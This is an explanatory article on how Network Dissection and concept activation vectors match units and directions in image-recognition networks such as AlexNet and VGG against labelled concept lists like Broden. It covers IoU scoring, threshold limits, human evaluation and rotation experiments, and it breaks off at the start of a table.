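# Network Dissection and Concept Activation Vectors: Matching Vision Networks Against Lists of Human Concepts

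## Units, directions and the idea of a concept inventory

Network Dissection and concept activation vectors, both from 2017, are methods for finding out what an image-recognition network has learned. Both start with named concepts, such as dogs, stripes or kitchens, and search a trained network for something that corresponds to each one. Network Dissection examines the network's internal units one at a time, while a concept activation vector is a combination of many units, computed from example images. The result is a sort of inventory, which might show that a network has something for dogs and stripes but apparently nothing for kettles.

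Such an inventory is useful because nobody programs concepts like dogs and stripes into the network by hand. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training images. Training then adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers are mostly right, but the weights have no labels explaining what they do.

### From an image to activation maps

The networks here are convolutional networks, and AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition competition of 2012, is a convenient example. Its input is an image of 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. The first layer contains 96 small grids of weights, each 11 pixels on a side. The network lays one of these grids over a corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and, if the sum is negative, replaces it with zero. It then moves the grid along by four pixels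 and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The result is a 55 by 55 grid of 3,025 numbers, which are high where the image resembled the pattern in the weights and low or zero elsewhere.

That grid of numbers is an activation map. The set of weights that produced it, applied at every position, is a unit. (Other authors write "filter", "channel" or "neuron" for much the same thing.)

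Units in the second layer work in the same way, except that they slide over the 96 maps of the first layer instead of over the pixels, and so respond to arrangements of whatever the first layer picked up. Several layers on, the arrangements can be elaborate. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit for cars whose weights favour windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. Between some layers a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, give these dimensions for the AlexNet design:

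| Convolutional layer | Units | Size of each activation map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| 2 | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| 5 | 256 | 13 × 13 |

After the fifth layer, pooling reduces each map to 6 by 6, and the remaining layers, which have no spatial layout, turn the maps into one score per class. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) count 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers at this point but only 256 functionally distinct units, since all 36 positions in a map share the same weights.

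Each number in these late maps still corresponds to a place in the image. In principle it can depend on a region 195 pixels across, which is most of the picture. But when Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of an image and recorded how the activation changed, they found that the region that mattered was about 72 pixels across. A map therefore gives the rough location of whatever the unit responded to as well as the strength of the response, and Network Dissection relies on the location.

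### Directions in activation space

Reduce each map in a layer to one number, say its average, and an image becomes a list of numbers, one per unit. If a layer had two units, one could plot each image as a dot on graph paper. The fifth layer of AlexNet has 256, so the dots lie in a space of 256 dimensions with one axis for each unit. This is the layer's activation space. (Some analyses keep the positions within the map apart instead of averaging over them, which gives more dots or more axes but changes nothing in the idea.)

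A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. If *a* is the list of activations for an image and *v* a list of weights of the same length, the image's value along *v* is

*v · a* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ

If two units have activations of 3 and 1, and a direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the value along that direction is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit. The fifth layer has 256 units and infinitely many directions, and a concept could in principle align with any of them.

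### Objects and scenes

Nearly all of this research uses the same two training tasks. The first is object classification on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. Its usual training set has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The second is scene classification on Places, whose categories include kitchens, living rooms and coasts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used two versions of Places, one with 2.4 million images in 205 categories and one with 1.6 million in 365. Most of the networks are versions of AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet or ResNet, listed here from roughly shallowest to deepest.

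Researchers can train the same network design on both collections and compare what forms inside each network. Places is also useful because it labels a photograph "bedroom" without labelling the bed. If a unit in a network trained on Places responds to beds, the network learned to detect them without bed labels.

### Reading units by eye

Before 2017, researchers usually learned what a unit did by visual inspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the early work as largely manual, with researchers going through units one by one and reporting what they saw. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus set all the other activations in a unit's layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, which gave a picture of the pattern that had activated the unit. Girshick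 and colleagues used a simpler method. They computed one unit's activation on about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest activations. Of the six units they showed, one responded to people, another to text and another to red blobs. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, which makes it hard to label.

Zhou and colleagues at MIT did the most systematic labelling by hand, in a 2015 conference paper. They ran some 200,000 images through two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, and kept the images that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image was responsible, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a different small patch covered, and looked for the patches that changed the activation when covered. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the top 60 images for a unit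 with the responsible regions highlighted. They wrote a word or phrase for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers deliberately gave the workers no dictionary to choose from because they feared it would bias the answers or hide something interesting.

In about 60 per cent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the phrase. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, while late layers had more for objects and scenes. The paper became well known because the Places network had more units for objects than the ImageNet network did, although it had never been given object labels. In its last pooled layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The objects were mainly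 ones useful for recognising scenes. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene category, compared with 0.54 for how common the object was.

In the same layer, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggested that either learning was unfinished or these units represented scenes in a second way, through textures and parts, but they could not determine which. Sixty images are also a very small fraction of a pool that size. A phrase that fits them describes what activates a unit most strongly, but leaves open how the unit responds to the many images that activate it moderately.

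In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that scored highest on single units and along random directions, in a small network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. Both sets of images looked coherent. For example, the digits that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lay in the space of activations as a whole and that individual units had no special standing. They may be right, but people are also good at finding a theme in any short row of pictures, and the comparison was made by eye, with no score to distinguish the two explanations. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, counts this subjectivity as a major limitation of visualisation, because the people who interpret the pictures are typically the ones who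 invented the method.

Labelling units by hand also takes a lot of work. AlexNet has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers, so at 60 images per unit, one worker labelling each unit once would mean viewing more than 80,000 images. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page include a unit numbered 2001 from one late layer of a ResNet, so that layer alone would need more than all of AlexNet's convolutional layers. The labels also can't be reused, because unit 13 in one network has nothing to do with unit 13 in another, even if the two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting point. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) called human evaluation "not scalable" to networks of ResNet's size. Zhou and two of his co-authors on that paper had worked on the hand-labelling study.

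### Writing the list first

Researchers can instead start with a list of concepts, gather images in which people have already marked where each concept appears, and use a program to check the network against every concept on the list.

Smaller concept inventories existed earlier. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a very large non-convolutional network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. The best unit was 81.7 per cent accurate, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "no face" every time. They also tested for two other concepts, cat faces and human bodies. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used a list of 105 object parts, such as wheels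 and torsos, with a box drawn around each instance. They adjusted the detections of each AlexNet unit to fit the boxes better and searched for the best combination of units for each part, but still found only 34 of the 105 parts, mostly large or distinctive ones. Earlier papers, based on a few units and a few images, had given a much more optimistic impression.

Bau and colleagues widened the list to 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes. To test units against it, they built a collection of labelled images called Broden and scored how well each unit's active region overlapped the labelled one. They objected that visualisations turn a network into pictures that somebody must then interpret. With a list, people do the interpretation once, when they label the images, and the same test can then be applied to every network. A computer can routinely compare 256 units with all 1,197 concepts, a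 total of 306,432 pairs.

A program can match a concept to a single unit or to a direction. A network has a fixed, finite set of units, so the program can test them all, and a match is informative partly because nobody built the unit to fit the concept. There are too many directions to test, so a researcher has to construct one from examples of the concept, as with concept activation vectors. Because the direction is built to fit the concept, its ability to separate the examples from other images is weaker evidence than a unit match that the network uses the concept. But a direction can capture a concept that is spread over several units, which a search of single units would miss.

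In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make a broader distinction between research that takes a network apart to find out what each component does and research that starts with a set of concepts and looks for components that match. They point out that methods that train a classifier to find a concept in a layer's activations, among which they include concept activation vectors, can identify only what the researcher was already looking for. Network Dissection combines elements of both approaches, because it examines every unit but can label units only with concepts from its list.

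Bau and colleagues noted that a unit matching an ordinary concept missing from Broden will score badly. Its score alone doesn't distinguish it from a unit that responds to nothing in particular. A neighbouring concept may also score well enough to pass. The hand labellers had written "horizontal lines" for one AlexNet unit, while Network Dissection's best match was "crosswalk"; either might be right. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects the problem of an incomplete list with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation in a limited set may only be the best of a bad lot.

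A longer list would fix ordinary omissions but would help less with the high-low frequency detectors that Olah and colleagues found in the early layers of GoogLeNet. These units respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth, blurry texture on the other. They seem to help find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. This makes sense once explained, but Olah and colleagues had not anticipated the detectors and were at first confused by them. Räz allows for a harder case, in which what the network represents corresponds to no concept that people have or could grasp.

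Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how much a concept list misses. After checking units against a list of 105 object parts, they showed people each unit's strongest responses and asked whether these had anything in common. People recognised several parts that weren't on the list. But on average, for any one class of object, only about 7 per cent of the units corresponded to a part and roughly another 10 per cent to something else nameable, such as a colour or a group of parts. People found nothing they could name in the rest. Each class was counted separately, so a unit with no common theme in pictures of horses might have had one in pictures of cars.

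## Matching single units to a labelled list: the Network Dissection procedure

Bau and colleagues built Broden (the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset") by merging five existing collections of labelled images. Broden is a probe dataset, a set of labelled images that researchers run through a trained network. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding concepts in networks, lists its size as 63,305 images.

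### Five collections, one list

ADE, a collection of photographed scenes, supplies all of Broden's scene labels and many of its objects and parts. Pascal-Context adds objects, Pascal-Part adds parts, OpenSurfaces supplies materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplies textures such as "chequered". A program labelled the colours automatically, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

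| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | Label applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | computed | 59,250 | individual pixels |

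The six categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but Broden has only 1,197 because one label can belong to several categories. According to the documentation of Continental's *BrodenHandle*, a tool for reading datasets in Broden's format, each label has a single name and a list of all the categories in which it has samples. If no label belongs to more than two categories, 179 labels belong to two.

Most of these are probably both objects and parts. In the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, the names of ADE's scenes and colours have a suffix that separates them from other labels, while its objects and parts share one vocabulary. ADE also allows one object to be part of another, and *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) proposes measuring how often this happens. For example, a door could be an object in a photograph of a hallway and part of a building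 in a photograph of a street.

When merging the collections, Bau and colleagues required every class to correspond to an English word and combined labels that shared a synonym. They excluded 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for "car", which could have merged cars with other things called machines. They also dropped words for position, such as "left" and "top", and any label with fewer than ten images. Under these rules, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black".

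These rules affect what the method can find. If a unit responds only to the legs of cats, the program compares it with all legs and with whole cats, and the unit will not fit either very well. A unit that responds only to the left side of things has no matching concept. The minimum of ten images is also low. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) cleaned up Broden before training a network on it. It manually removed objects and parts with inconsistent labels, then dropped objects that appeared in fewer than 50 images or covered fewer than 50,000 pixels, and parts that appeared in fewer than 20 images. It also mapped the scene labels onto the 365 categories of Places. The cleaned version, Broden+, has 1,002 classes.

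### From activation maps to a label

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it were a program for outlining a concept in an image. They test how well it outlines lamps, then how well it outlines kitchens, and so on through the whole list. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the finished network and record each unit's activation maps. The network's weights do not change.
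2. Find a threshold *T* for each unit, such that only 0.5 per cent of its activations are higher, counting every position in every image. In AlexNet's fifth layer, a unit has 169 positions in each of 63,305 images, or about 10.7 million activations. *T* lies just below the highest 53,500 of them.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask, which is the grid that marks the pixels belonging to a concept. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest original values.
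4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*. These pixels are the unit's active region, *M*.
5. Compare *M* with the region *L* that carries the label for a concept. Count the pixels the two regions share and the pixels they cover together, add up each count over the images, and divide:

   IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

6. Repeat step 5 for every concept and give the unit the label with the highest IoU (intersection over union). If this IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

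The second step, setting a separate threshold for each unit, is necessary because activations can have very different scales in different units. A single threshold for the whole layer might leave some units active almost everywhere and others almost nowhere. With separate thresholds, every unit's active region has about the same total size, although it may be spread over thousands of images for one unit and only a few hundred for another.

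The fifth step adds across all images before dividing, so it produces one score for the whole dataset rather than an average of per-image scores. If a unit outlines a lamp perfectly in one photograph but is also active in a hundred photographs without lamps, it gets a low score for lamps.

The sums for a concept include only images that have at least one label from the same category. The texture photographs, for instance, have no object labels, so a unit's correct response to a chair in one of them would be counted as an error. In the released code, the "primary" category of a label with several categories is the one in which it covers the most area, and this category determines which images count.

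This avoids unfair penalties but makes some of the tests narrower than they seem. The 47 textures have an average of 140 images each, so texture scores depend on at most 6,580 images, about a tenth of Broden. A unit labelled "chequered" responded more to chequered patterns than to other textures in those photographs. It might also respond to bookshelves in ADE's pictures of living rooms, which would not reduce its texture score.

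A made-up example shows how the scores work. Suppose there are 1,000 images of 50,000 pixels each, all with labels in every category. That makes 50 million pixels, and a unit's active region covers 0.5 per cent of them, or 250,000. The program compares this region with three concepts:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels shared with the active region | Pixels covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
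| Lamp | 400,000 | 90,000 | 560,000 | 0.161 |
| Yellow | 2,000,000 | 130,000 | 2,120,000 | 0.061 |
| Table | 1,500,000 | 60,000 | 1,690,000 | 0.036 |

"Table" scores below 0.04. "Lamp" and "yellow" both score above it, and the unit is labelled a lamp detector because "lamp" scores higher. But only 36 per cent of the unit's active region is on lamps, while 52 per cent is yellow. "Yellow" scores lower because the images contain many yellow pixels outside the active region. IoU favours concepts that cover about the same area as the unit's active region, even if another concept describes more of that region.

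The released program saves the best label in each of the six categories for every unit, so a user could see, for example, that "yellow" was a unit's runner-up. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, but they analyse only the top label. Testing the fifth layer of AlexNet takes about 40 minutes.

### Concepts that are too large or too small to match

The two thresholds together limit which concepts a unit can match. The following calculation, which Bau and colleagues do not give, assumes that a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the images that count, the same share as in Broden as a whole.

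A unit's IoU with a large concept is highest when the unit's entire active region lies inside the concept. The intersection is then 0.5 per cent of all pixels, and the union is the concept's own area. If the concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, the IoU is 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. If it covers 12.5 per cent, the IoU is 0.04. No unit can therefore be a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, even if the unit never responds to anything else.

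Colours are the category most obviously affected. Every pixel has one of eleven colours, so the average colour covers 9.1 per cent of the pixels and can reach an IoU of at most 0.055. A perfect detector for such a colour would barely pass, and the most common colours may be impossible to match.

Small concepts have the opposite problem. If a concept covers less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels, it can fill less than a twenty-fifth of the unit's active region, so the IoU again stays below 0.04. For example, an object that appears in ten images out of 20,000 and fills a tenth of each covers 0.005 per cent of the pixels, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.01. Some of the rarer objects in Broden may therefore have no realistic chance of a match.

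These limits change when the assumption fails. For example, a unit that is active on 2 per cent of the pixels in the texture photographs could match a texture that covers up to half of all the pixels in those photographs. Units with zero activation at more than 99.5 per cent of positions can have smaller active regions, which helps them match rare concepts.

In a longer journal version of the work, Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold between the top 0.25 per cent and the top 4 per cent and looked at the labels in AlexNet's fifth layer. They found fewer objects with thresholds tighter than the usual 0.5 per cent. With looser ones, more units had labels for colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the usual threshold, but "brown" became the best label for both when the threshold was loose.

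Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it brings out what is specific to each unit. That seems reasonable, since the painting unit and the horse unit clearly differ in their strongest responses. But part of the change is arithmetic, because using the top 4 per cent of activations removes the upper limit on the size of a concept, so large concepts such as "brown" can score much higher. The label "horse" therefore depends on the threshold as well as the unit, and it describes only the unit's strongest activations.

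### Comparing the labels with human descriptions

Bau and colleagues also checked whether people agreed with the labels. They used the AlexNet trained on Places because the earlier hand-labelling study had collected descriptions of its units. Three people had written a phrase for each unit and rated their confidence in it. The most common phrase became the human label, or the most confident one if all three disagreed. A unit counted as interpretable if other people then judged its label valid.

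For each interpretable unit, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were human labels and others came from Network Dissection. The phrases appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
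|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection's labels are worst in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the list, which has too few colours and textures to describe most of the units there. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels, so about 138 of the layer's 256 units had an accepted label.

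Zhou and colleagues report that in the fifth layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of the program's labels for object units and 90 per cent of the human labels. For the 21 scene units, raters accepted slightly more of the program's labels (86 per cent) than of the human ones (81 per cent). Textures were by far the program's weakest category: raters accepted only 39 per cent of its labels for the 23 texture units, but 96 per cent of the human ones. People evidently had no difficulty describing these units, so the problem is probably in the list or the scoring. An example may be a fourth-layer unit that human labellers called a detector for windows, for which the program's best match was "chequered". A window with many panes does look chequered, but "windows" is a more informative description of what the unit responds to.

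The comparison somewhat favors the human labels. Each had already passed one vote, which was how its unit qualified as interpretable, while the program's labels had not. The gap might have been smaller if both sets of labels had been screened in the same way.

The check also leaves out every unit for which people had no valid description. The program can label those units too, and some of the labels will score above 0.04. The raters didn't judge these labels, so the table doesn't show how often the program finds a concept where people see no common theme.

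### Concepts missing from the list

Some units score badly only because Broden lacks the right concept. One example from Zhou and colleagues is "the corner of a room", which is easy to recognise but hard to name in one word. Every class in Broden has to correspond to an English word, so merging in more collections under the same rule would probably not add this concept.

Their second example is a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools, a more specific concept than any in Broden. The nearest object is "chair". Suppose the unit's active region contains only chair legs and covers 3 per cent of all chair pixels. Its IoU with "chair" is 0.03, so it doesn't count as a detector. Its score is low because it ignores seats and backs, even though it responds only to chairs. "Leg" is also on the list, but it includes animal legs.

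In both cases, researchers would have to look at the images again, as they did before 2017, to discover that the unit is selective.

### The 2020 version

Broden also limited researchers to images in which people had already outlined the concepts. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed this limit by replacing the human outlines with a segmentation model, a second neural network that labels the pixels of any image. They used the model from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, in a version trained on ADE.

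They applied the new method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had been trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene categories of Places. Instead of Broden, they could use photographs from Places that had been held out of training. They could also run the segmentation model on the output of a network that generates pictures, where nobody could have outlined the objects beforehand.

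The active region now consists of the top 1 per cent of activations, up from 0.5 per cent, while the minimum IoU for a detector is still 0.04. By the same calculation as before, the largest concept that a unit can match grows from 12.5 to 25 per cent of the pixels.

The number of concepts rose from 1,197 to 1,825, but the new list is not really broader. It has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, which add up to 1,823, and the paper does not explain the other two. Scenes and textures are gone. Many of the parts are not separate concepts in the ordinary sense, because Bau and colleagues divided each kind of object into a top, bottom, left and right half and counted each half as a part. The 335 kinds of object produce 1,340 halves, and without these the list has only 112 parts and fewer than 500 concepts in total.

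Adding the halves reverses the decision to drop words for position from Broden. A unit that responds to the top of a certain object now has a matching concept, but a finer distinction, such as the legs of wooden stools, still depends on whether the segmentation model can label it.

The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU is 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. These errors might partly explain a unit's low IoU. They can also raise a unit's IoU if the unit makes the same mistake as the model, such as confusing a bright window with a lamp.

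### Whether the scores are too low to mean anything

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that even the best examples have an IoU of only about 30 per cent, and that Bau and colleagues set the threshold at a surprisingly low 0.04 without explaining why. He also argues that to represent a concept, a unit must play the concept's role in the network's predictions as well as being active in the same places as the concept.

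Scores can be low even for units displayed as examples. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show 30 units from three networks as detectors for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. The units' scores range from 0.058 to 0.293, and these are presumably among the more convincing cases.

IoU is a strict measure, however, and can't be read as a percentage of agreement. Two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of 0.33. For an IoU of 0.30, they would have to share 46 per cent. The threshold of 0.04 is still low, because two equal regions reach it by sharing less than 8 per cent of their area.

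Even an IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. If the active region covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels and is unrelated to the concept, the expected IoU is below 0.005 whatever the size of the concept, so the threshold is at least eight times as high. But airplanes, for example, are often surrounded by sky, so a unit that responds to some feature of the sky could overlap with them more than chance would predict. An IoU of 0.05 is therefore evidence of some connection between the unit and the concept, but not necessarily that the unit detects the concept.

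The coarse activation maps also lower the scores. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the map for a 224 by 224 pixel image has 14 by 14 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart, so a unit can hardly follow the outline of an object. Small shifts also reduce the IoU. A 50 by 50 pixel region of the right size and shape scores only 0.47 if it is 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 too far down. Zhou and colleagues mention that the enlarged maps may be out of place by a few pixels.

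For comparison, the segmentation model itself averages 23.4 per cent for objects, and it was trained to outline them using examples drawn by people, whereas the scene classifier was given no outlines. The comparison is rough, because the average covers many rare and difficult objects and the model may do much better on something as distinctive as an airplane.

Bau and colleagues don't explain why they set the IoU threshold at 0.04, but they report that other thresholds change the number of detectors without changing the ranking of the networks. That is a good reason to accept the threshold for comparing networks, but deciding whether a particular unit deserves its label requires some evidence besides the IoU.

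Bau and colleagues provide such evidence for one unit in the 2020 paper. Unit 150, in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, has the label "airplane" and an IoU of 9.0 per cent. The network's training data had no airplane labels, but it included five scene categories related to aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar", whose photographs don't always contain an airplane.

They tested the unit on ImageNet, which has different images and categories from Places. Two of its 1,000 classes are airplanes: "airliner" and "warplane". They ignored the outline and counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded a fixed value. The balanced accuracy was 85.6 per cent. This is the average of the percentage of airplanes correctly accepted and the percentage of other images correctly rejected, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

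This is good evidence that a unit with a low IoU can carry information about a concept. Rough arithmetic suggests why the IoU is so low. The five aviation categories make up 1.4 per cent of the Places photographs. If airplanes fill a fifth of each of these and rarely appear elsewhere, they cover about 0.27 per cent of all pixels. The unit's active region has to cover 1 per cent, so even if it included every airplane completely, its IoU could not exceed 0.27. A score of 0.09 is a third of that maximum.

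But the same arithmetic also supports Freiesleben. On these assumptions, only about a tenth of the unit's active region is on airplanes. Even if airplanes filled every photograph in the five categories, the figure would be at most a fifth. Most of what activates unit 150 above its threshold is something else, which the label does not identify.

The accuracy of 85.6 per cent also overstates how useful the unit would be in practice. Suppose it misses 14.4 per cent of airplanes and wrongly accepts 14.4 per cent of everything else. In a collection like ImageNet, with two airplane classes and 998 others of similar size, only about one in 85 of the images it accepted would show an airplane. The unit is much more likely to be highly active for an airplane than for another object, but a high activation is still weak evidence that an image contains one.

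Unit 150 is also a single example that Bau and colleagues selected. They report a similar test for one other unit, in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. The unit is labelled for windows, and its peak activation predicts with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. The network also produces large windows while the unit is inactive. Neither test covers units that barely exceed 0.04, which matter most for Freiesleben's complaint about the threshold.

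A higher IoU does not guarantee an accurate label either. The project page lists unit 759 of a GoogLeNet layer as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, well above that of unit 150. Zhou and colleagues describe the same unit as responding to jets and to white ellipsoids. Broden has "airplane" but apparently nothing for white ellipsoids, so the program could match only half of that description. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.04 to 0.10 would not have removed this misleading label.

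## What the counts of matched units showed

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit. Five units that all match "dog" add one to the count. Comparing this number between networks is only worthwhile if single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units, and Szegedy and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that they aren't.

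Bau and colleagues framed the disagreement as two hypotheses. The first is that units match concepts only because most directions in activation space do, so replacing the units with random directions should leave the number of matches about the same. The second is that matches are rare and training lines concepts up with the units in particular, in which case the number should fall.

### Rotating AlexNet's fifth layer

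The test used the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Bau and colleagues filled a 256 by 256 table with random numbers, then adjusted them to give 256 directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Switching to these directions rotates the activation space, which changes the axes but not the distances between images. They then treated each new axis as a unit and computed its activation map, threshold and best label in the same way.

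A layer with only two units, one for lamps and one for beds, shows what a rotation does. After a 45-degree rotation, one new axis is 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × bed, and the other is 0.71 × bed − 0.71 × lamp. The first responds equally to lamps and beds, so it outlines neither very well, but the second still picks out beds. With 256 units, a new axis is much less likely to pick out a single concept, because it mixes all the units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each.

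The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on the 365-category version of Places, and the count dropped in both.

The rotation doesn't destroy any information. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output for an image *x*, *g* is the rest of the network and *Q* is the rotation, the rotated output is *Qf*(*x*). Applying the reverse rotation, *Q*ᵀ, restores the original exactly:

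*g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

A network that applies *Q*ᵀ at the start of its next layer therefore gives the same answers as before. Zhou and colleagues also checked that the later layers could learn from rotated activations without *Q*ᵀ built in. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after the fifth layer, then retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy was initially 50.3 per cent. After retraining, it was 51.9 per cent without a rotation and 51.7 per cent with one.

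The experiment also suggests why random directions had looked meaningful in 2013. Zhou and colleagues show the rotated axis that best matches "head". Its top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit. A direction's top few images can share a theme even when it outlines the concept poorly in other images.

The original layer and its rotated copy contain the same information, and Bau and colleagues tested both with the same images and the same concept list. The fall in the count must therefore come from the choice of axes, not from concepts missing from Broden or a difference in what the network learned. Units are more interpretable than random directions, but they aren't the best available axes. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that searches for a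 good rotation, and the rotations it finds make layers more interpretable than their own units do.

### Why the unit axes are special

The likely reason is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It acts on each unit separately, so it treats the unit axes differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, though many still don't.

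Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes can pass through a ReLU, meaning that a change *A* made before the ReLU has the same effect as some change *B* made after it. The only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, both of which keep the same set of axes.

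Rotating the units' values before the ReLU changes the network's output in ways that no fixed set of weights in the next layer can reverse for every possible image. Suppose two units have the values (3, −1) for one image and (3, −2) for another. The ReLU turns both into (3, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both images. A 45-degree rotation before the ReLU could instead give about (2.8, 1.4) and (3.5, 0.7). The ReLU doesn't change these values because none are negative, so the next layer receives a different input for each image.

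In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how rotating a layer's values affects accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network to 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then rotated the first layer's values before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained everything above it, and repeated this for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as far as it would have if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. The rotation in Bau and colleagues' experiment was harmless because it came after the ReLU.

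If the ReLU makes the units special, removing it should remove their advantage over random directions. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of units that matched a concept. In a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, the number stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU, the number rose. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) adds evidence from networks with new activation functions that single out axes other than the units. After training, activations clustered around those axes and not around the units.

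Both networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer matching units to begin with, even though they had learned to classify the same 1,000 kinds of object. They may represent familiar concepts along directions that combine several units, rely on features that have no label in Broden, or have learned fewer concepts and classify objects without them. A random rotation can't show which explanation is right, because it would be very unlikely to align with the right directions even if every concept on the list had one.

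The same difficulty affects every comparison between networks. Rotating a layer changes only its axes, but a different design or training task can also change what the network learns.

### From colours to objects

The clearest pattern is within a single network. Zhou and colleagues sorted the units that people had found interpretable in the Places AlexNet by the kind of concept they responded to:

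| Layer | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
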